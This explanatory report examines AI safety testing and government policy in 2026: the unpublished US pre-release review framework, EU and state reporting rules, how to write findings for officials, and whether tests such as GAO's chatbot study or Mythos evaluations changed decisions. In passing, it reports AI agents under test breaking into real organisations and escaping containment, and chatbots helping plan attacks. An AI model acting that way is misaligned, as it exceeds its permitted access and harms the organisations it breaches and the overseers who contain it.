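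Unlike the 2024 report, CAISI's findings may still be reaching other federal agencies. The halt mainly cuts off everyone else, such as members of Congress, state health departments, hospitals and foreign governments. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget according to the story and about a sixth according to Transformer. But a centre that depends on the White House for prominence and money could find it harder to report something the White House doesn't want to hear.

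### The unpublished US framework

The order behind the halt is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026 after models with strong hacking abilities alarmed officials. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

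Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can let the government test a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Thirty days is long enough for a METR time-horizon evaluation but not for an eight-week laboratory trial. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a developer could take part fully without giving the government any evidence about biological misuse. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the section on testing does not require them to tell Congress or the states. Another section calls for officials to help operators such as rural hospitals obtain covered models for their own defence, where appropriate. A hospital might therefore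 receive a model without the government's assessment of it.

Critics dispute that the system is voluntary. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only". RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI agreed to this under pressure from the administration, and said the process should not become the long-term default. No law penalises a developer for refusing, but the government can apply pressure in other ways, such as the export controls it placed on Mythos and Fable.

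An unnamed White House official said agencies had completed the framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House has not published it (CBS News, September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group complains that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight, which companies can release their products and to which customers (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

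The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's reply of 30 October. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total:

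- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security
- 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access to a model

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the lists of partners were commercially confidential. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, found no court ruling on these arguments.

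According to the descriptions of the records, the messages to companies began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was apparently approving customers before it had finished the rules for doing so.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

The strongest argument for keeping the tests and their results secret is that developers who could read the benchmark could train a model to do well or badly on it, and attackers who could read the results would learn which models to use. Early knowledge of what AI can do may also have strategic value. Semafor's *View* column argues that the framework's real use is to give the US government a head start on cyber attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. Companies may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they can rely on confidentiality.

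The same column suggests there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. That seems to weaken the argument for secrecy, since immature tests are the most likely to contain mistakes that an outsider could catch.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert checks either step. The article proposes assigning these checks to federally funded research centres that already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The article acknowledges that this would take more time and resources.

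Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He thought officials should explain such decisions publicly. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside evaluators.

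Security is a persuasive reason to withhold test questions, attack methods and the details of unrepaired flaws. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the rules about who reviews a model and who may use it early. If a threshold were published, a developer might keep a model just below it, but the government could describe the abilities it measures without giving the exact score. UK AISI already publishes success rates and describes its simulated networks while withholding attack details.

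A White House spokesperson has also defended withholding unclassified materials, saying that their being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption*. This is a weaker claim than saying that release would gravely damage national security, and it would justify withholding almost anything.

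Secrecy could also affect other governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them. If so, a British ministry could lose its best source of early evidence. Some sharing has evidently continued, because UK AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which would normally require OpenAI's cooperation.

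### What developers must test and report

European Union law imposes duties that the American order does not. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

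Article 55 doesn't specify how many testers a company needs or how long they must try. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. Signatories agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and these scenarios help them decide what to test. They also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they put it on the market. They need to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office therefore gets the findings early, but a health ministry in a member state may still have to ask for them.

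Several American states have their own AI laws. The law firm Mintz (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois define the models they cover by computing power, whereas the federal order uses a classified test. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new frontier models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under these laws, state officials can get information without federal help, though developers still write most of it.

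At the federal level, AI companies have mostly made promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House and the companies set dates on 3 December for each company to hire an external auditor (by 31 December) and have minimum internal standards in place (by 31 January 2027). Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January. None of these milestones involves publishing the auditors' findings. A new federal task force is also due to report on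 AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

Congress may make some of this compulsory. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties. The government would then be guaranteed to see a model, but people outside the security agencies might not learn the result. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by 1 December. Democrats won both houses in November and have promised more oversight, so the rules could change considerably in 2027.

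### Writing a finding an official can use

Testers often can't control whether their work is published, but they can write it so that it stays accurate when summarised. A usable finding states the claim, what the result is compared with, how uncertain it is, which model version it concerns, which decision it bears on, and what the writer has withheld.

Suppose the health ministry has run its trial on groups of amateur programmers. With invented results, an official drafts this sentence for the minister:

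> Tests prove that the new model will double cyberattacks on hospitals.

The trial measured whether groups learned how to attack a hospital, which is only one of the steps to a successful attack. The word "prove" also hides the margin of error, and the minister can't tell which model was tested or what to do about it. A better version would be:

> In October 2026, 38 of 100 amateur groups learned how to attack a copy of a hospital network using version 2.1 of the model with its safeguards on. Of 100 similar groups with only a search engine and ordinary security software, 20 did. The success rate was 1.9 times as high with the model (95 per cent interval: 1.2 to 3.0). The trial did not test whether groups could carry out a real attack or evade defenders. The 38 per cent success rate is above the 30 per cent threshold at which the ministry had decided to ask the company to restrict the model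 to vetted users. This summary omits the groups' prompts, which the company and the national cyber agency have received.

The interval includes 2, so the trial doesn't settle whether the model doubles the success rate. The minister can act anyway, because the ministry set its trigger at 30 per cent to allow for this sort of error. If the ministry had not fixed a trigger in advance, the two sides could now argue about whether 1.9 was close enough.

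A minister may read only one sentence about a trial, so the writer should decide which one it is. Otherwise, somebody who knows less about the trial will summarise it. The sentence could be: "With the model, 38 per cent of amateur groups learned how to attack a test hospital, compared with 20 per cent without it, which is above our limit for requesting restrictions." The uncertainty interval and the model version should come directly below it.

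Withholding the prompts is reasonable, and GAO withheld its own, but readers need to know that something is missing. The government's reply to Protect Democracy is a useful model. The government released none of the records but had to list each one with its date, length and the grounds for withholding it. A test report can include a similar list and name an office where officials with the right clearance can request the rest.

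## Judging whether findings changed policy

A health minister might read that 38 per cent of amateur groups in a trial learned how to attack a test hospital, and restrict the model the next day. The trial changed policy if the finding persuaded her, but not if she had decided a week earlier because of a newspaper story. The two cases look much the same from outside. Testers and exercise organisers have a reason to credit the trial, because showing influence helps them raise money.

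It helps to separate four levels of influence. An official may receive a finding, understand it, cite it, or decide differently because of it.

It is easiest to establish that policymakers received a finding. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, officials from the Department of Homeland Security showed lawmakers how two AI models responded to a request for an attack plan. The model with its protections in place refused, while the one with its refusal mechanism disabled gave step-by-step instructions. Those lawmakers certainly received the finding, but showing that they understood it would require evidence that they knew the demonstration was about refusals and did not measure uplift.

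Citations of a report can be traced through documents. In November 2025 three Republican committee leaders asked Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange to testify, and in their letters they highlighted an Anthropic report on a partly autonomous Chinese cyber operation (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). The hearing that apparently followed, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security), also covered quantum computing and cloud services, so the committee may have planned a hearing anyway and used Anthropic's report to choose a witness.

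Officials don't always pass through the levels in order. For example, an official might cite a report she hasn't read, or act on a briefing she can't cite because it is classified.

### Tracing a decision

To judge whether a finding changed a decision, an assessor can start with the order of events. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND warned a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly give a country a "wonder weapon" in cyberspace, or escape human control. Senator Mike Rounds urged the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that he had just come out of a closed meeting with US Cyber Command and two Pentagon technology offices. They are at least as likely as RAND to have influenced him.

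Officials' stated reasons are useful too, though people tend to give their most respectable reason. Documents are better, especially those written before the outcome was known. FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says* describes an example from December 2024. GAO had examined 17 assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure, and none measured both how severe a harm would be and how likely it was. GAO recommended that DHS update its guidance, and DHS agreed. The agreement gave outsiders a specific action by a named department to check a year later, though it did not itself change the guidance.

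A decision may also contain a detail that only one finding would explain. If the health ministry had said it would restrict the model to vetted users once its trial result passed 30 per cent, and it does so when that happens, the restriction is evidence that the trial influenced the decision.

The hardest step is to judge what would have happened without the finding. If *p*₁ is the chance of the decision with the finding and *p*₀ the chance without it, the probability that the finding made the difference, once the decision has happened, is

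(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

This assumes that the finding never dissuades anyone from making the decision. Suppose the minister had a 60 per cent chance of restricting the model without the trial, and the trial raised this to 90 per cent. If she did restrict it, the chance that the trial made the difference is one third. If her chance of restricting it without the trial was only 10 per cent, the chance that the trial made the difference is 89 per cent.

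Nobody can observe *p*₀, but the ministry can make it easier to estimate. Before the trial results are available, it can ask the officials involved to write down what they would do without them.

The table gives verdicts on five cases in which people have claimed, or might claim, that a test or scenario influenced a government.

| Finding and possible result | Highest level shown | Did it change a decision? | Confidence |
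| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAO's chatbot test and Senator Hassan's hearings | Cited | Probably the topic of a hearing, not her interest in AI | Moderate |
| *AI 2027* and Vice-President Vance | Received | No sign of it | Moderate |
| Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 executive order | Decided differently | Yes, in its timing and its focus on hacking | High |
| Summer 2026 agent incidents and the September accord | Received | Possibly | Low |
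| European exercises and later government action | Received | Open | No verdict |

### A senator's promised hearings

GAO dated its report on four chatbots 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. That day Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security committee from January, cited the finding, promised that one of the committee's first hearings would examine the risks of AI, and called on Congress to pass legislation quickly.

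Hassan had also asked for the investigation. People who commission one are usually worried already, and she had been for years. Manchester Ink Link's *D.C. Homeland Security committee Q&A with Sen. Hassan* describes a May 2023 hearing at which she questioned GAO's chief data scientist about AI's safety risks. Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026) reports that August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, also asked GAO in March to review how malicious actors use AI. Hassan can call hearings because of the November elections.

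She would probably have held some hearing on AI anyway. If the chance of a hearing was 70 per cent without the report and 90 per cent with it, there is about a 22 per cent chance that the hearing happened because of the report. These figures are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones under which GAO deserves most of the credit for the hearing. The report probably had more effect on the hearing's topic. If all four chatbots had resisted the investigators, a hearing on how chatbots help attackers would have been much harder to justify.

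Hassan's summary also went further than the evidence. She said that without action by Congress it was a question of "when – not if" someone uses AI to carry out a major attack. GAO called the misuse of AI a growing risk, but its four tests can't show that an attack is inevitable. The January hearing will be a better check on whether the report matters, because the witness list and any draft bill may draw on details that only GAO supplied.

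### A vice-president who read the scenario

The claim that J. D. Vance read *AI 2027* comes from his interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, released on 21 May 2025 (Douthat, 2025). In the machine-made transcript, Vance says that he is worried about AI and adds, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He had not listened to that guest's episode.

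Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, though he doesn't name the paper or its author. Six days earlier, Douthat had published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, and Douthat had just reminded Vance of his last guest's prophecies of doom. Sympathetic accounts don't mention that this is an inference. Rodriguez and Cox, for instance, describe the scenario as "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance".

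It is less clear what he took from it. He worried about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots and about a world in which no bank account is secure. He was optimistic about jobs, and compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left the country with more bank tellers than before. Douthat pointed out that this assumed a fairly slow pace of change, whereas in *AI 2027* AI overtakes people within three years.

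Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. That dilemma is central to *AI 2027*, and the fact that he did not dismiss a pause outright may be some evidence of the scenario's influence. But American officials were talking about a technology race with China long before the scenario appeared, so his answer doesn't show where he got the idea.

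By September 2026, Vance had rejected the darker ending of *AI 2027*. Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*, relays a New York Post interview in which Vance said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life and called the steady erosion of privacy a much bigger concern. He may have read the scenario attentively and disagreed with it, which is a legitimate response to any scenario.

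Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy and was not a recommendation, so it is hard to say what would count as success in changing policy. No public decision by Vice President Vance can be traced to it. We can be only moderately confident that it did not influence him, because a scenario could make someone quicker to take a later warning seriously without leaving any trace.

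### Mythos and the June order

Vance did react to a later warning, about a model that existed. The accounts by GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, by Gokmen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’*, and by Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, together give this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
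| --- | --- |
| 20 March | The White House proposes to leave AI companies largely unregulated |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts access to it because of its hacking ability |
| About 10 April | The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve call in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks |
| April | After a White House briefing, Vance tells AI chief executives that local governments can't defend against such attacks |
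| Late May | President Trump postpones signing an order on testing |
| 2 June | He signs a very similar one |

The timing is strong evidence that the findings changed policy. The White House set out a hands-off policy less than three weeks before Anthropic's announcement and changed direction within weeks after it. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that concerns about Mythos triggered the order. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes the order partly to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had a similar ability.

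The administration had other reasons to act. GZERO Media points out that voters were turning against AI because of jobs and energy bills, and that the administration may have wanted access to Mythos for itself. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) adds that companies had been submitting models for voluntary federal testing for a few years, so the idea was not new. But concern about jobs and energy bills is unlikely to have led to a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order's testing section covers only cyber capabilities, which suggests that one finding prompted it.

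Confidence is therefore high that Mythos's abilities influenced both the decision to issue an order and the order's subject, but low that any particular test did. In April the government's cyber defence agency had no access to the model, according to GZERO Media, and nobody has published what the White House briefing contained. UK AISI's results may have contributed, or officials may have relied entirely on Anthropic's account.

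Mythos put testing on the president's agenda, but the finding had much less effect on how strict the order was, which lobbying decided. Lennett describes an overnight campaign against the May draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted". Trump explained the delay by saying he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners. Companies wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30.

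### Agent incidents, guardrails and an accord

The July incidents, in which agents under test broke into real organisations, were more alarming than a simulation, and officials responded. By 5 August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary accord with President Trump.

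Statements by the president and Vance count against the idea that the incidents led directly to the accord, because neither man sounded persuaded by them to impose limits. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) reports that in mid-September the president wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and complained of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vance told the companies that if they were building Frankenstein they should stop, but he suspected that their requests for regulation were a "Trojan Horse".

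This doesn't rule out influence on the accord, because a president can reject binding rules and still welcome a voluntary promise. The incidents may also have influenced the companies more than the government. But the companies had other motives. Tucker reports that they were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts, and their chief executives had been calling for regulation. A former employee of one leading company had also just warned of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity by 2030.

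The accord's contents don't establish whether the incidents influenced it. Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight could address almost any concern about AI companies. A commitment on how to seal off test environments, or on who must be told about an escape and how soon, would have been much clearer evidence of the incidents' influence. The incidents may have contributed, but confidence in even that is low.

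UK AISI's response to its own incident is easier to trace because the institute itself controlled the rule on internet access and could tighten it.

### What could show that an exercise worked

The officials in the German, Dutch and French exercises learned of the findings unusually directly, because they produced them. They also discussed how a government could use such a crisis to win money and political support for lasting preparations. Shamir and colleagues record this discussion and the officials' requests, but name no government action that followed. Their report, published in July 2026, was not meant as a follow-up study, so this omission is weak evidence either way on whether the exercises changed policy.

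An assessor could check whether, after the exercise, the government created a new budget for AI evaluators or signed a procurement contract that obliges a developer to share information. Neither would be conclusive, because a European government could have picked up these ideas in many other places. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum held in the US Capitol in September 2025, with about 80 participants and no exercise. The forum still produced a list of options that included independent evaluation, better information from developers and closer work with allies. An agreed threshold at which AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis would be better evidence, because fewer people were asking for one.

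Surveys could detect a change in officials' beliefs much sooner. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that evaluations of how Intelligence Rising, the game about an AI race, affected participants were still forthcoming. They had noticed that, over the years, players arrived knowing more about AI risk. A study comparing early players with later ones would therefore mix that trend with any effect of the game.

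Research on forecasters suggests how far beliefs can move. The laboratory result led Parry and colleagues' participants to cut their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak by a third, while the imagined invasion in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment more than tripled an estimate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and neither group consisted of officials in an exercise. But they suggest that a vivid story can change people's estimates a lot without giving them any new evidence. If an exercise changes what officials believe, someone still has to assess whether the new belief is better.

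The European exercises had 45 to 60 players in all. Suppose each had rated, before and after, how urgently the government needs its own AI testers. With the usual 5 per cent test, the average shift that such a survey has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

2.8 / √*n*

where *n* is the number of officials and the answer is in standard deviations of their individual changes. This gives 0.42 for 45 officials and 0.36 for 60. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, the survey would reliably detect an average shift of about one point. It would miss a half-point shift about seven times in ten.

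That is the best case, because it treats the players as independent. If the room they played in accounts for a tenth of the variation in how much their answers changed, 51 officials in three rooms provide only about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the smallest shift the survey could reliably detect rises to about 0.63 standard deviations.

A before-and-after survey also can't show what caused the shift. If organisers ask the second set of questions months later, the news may have changed people's minds, as Mythos might have done in spring 2026. If they ask on the same afternoon, they avoid that problem but measure a first reaction that may fade. Some players will also give the answer they think the organisers want when asked that soon.

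Researchers would need about 98 officials in each group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between players and a randomly chosen comparison group that only reads the scenario. That means five to seven exercises of the European size. They could pool sessions from several countries if all of them used the same scenario and questions. They should also record at least one thing officials do, such as whether each player's agency has a list of exposed hospitals six months later.

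### Where a test can stop a release

A company can act on its own test results much more directly. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The same organisation ran the tests, set the standards and controlled the release. Delaying a product also costs money, which makes the stated reason easier to believe. Confidence is high that the tests changed the decision, but lower that they were the only cause, because OpenAI was already under pressure over the break-in at Hugging Face and outsiders have to rely mostly on the company's own account.

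Anthropic made a similar choice in April, when it limited Mythos to selected organisations. But the company was free to relax that limit, and on the day Trump signed his order it announced an expansion from roughly 50 organisations to 200. OpenAI's delay did not hold up its later models for long either, since UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December. A company's decision covers only its own products and lasts only as long as the company chooses, so a health ministry can't treat it as a substitute for policy.

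Governments can also link findings to decisions somewhat directly if they control access to something the company wants. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reports that the United States lifted its export controls on Mythos and Fable after Anthropic added more safeguards. If officials had said in advance which safeguards would be enough, and then tested them, this would be a very clear case of evidence changing a decision. Without a record that they did, the order of events only suggests it.

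### Influence in the wrong direction

A finding can change policy in ways that leave the public less informed about later findings. Alarm over Mythos helped produce the June order, and a halt to CAISI's public assessments followed. Analysts told Hindustan Times that security agencies were unlikely to share results with outside researchers the way CAISI had.

Alarm was probably not the only cause. Hindustan Times also reports a dispute within the administration, in which some officials thought the National Cyber Director was using the order to take over work that CAISI already did. OpenAI argued for keeping CAISI strong. Testers can't prevent such disputes, but before they have a frightening result, when fewer people have a reason to object, they can agree on what they will publish.

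People also pick out the findings that suit them. When Anthropic warned officials that Mythos was dangerous, it was also telling customers that the product was powerful, and Crilly reports that a security expert called the warnings "pure hype". Vance suspected that companies wanted regulation to escape antitrust law. Such motives are a good reason to want independent tests, but they don't make a result false. UK AISI found in its own tests that Mythos could take over a simulated company network.

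Politicians can be just as selective. They can cite the possibility of a sudden cyber weapon to call for restraint or to urge the Pentagon to move faster, and each side can quote the same testimony. One way to tell whether a finding influenced someone is to ask what they would have demanded if the test had come out the other way. If GAO's investigators had failed on all four platforms, a senator could still have asked for new laws by arguing that the next model might be worse. If a politician would make the same demand after either result, they are using the finding as an illustration, and the test has not changed their decision.
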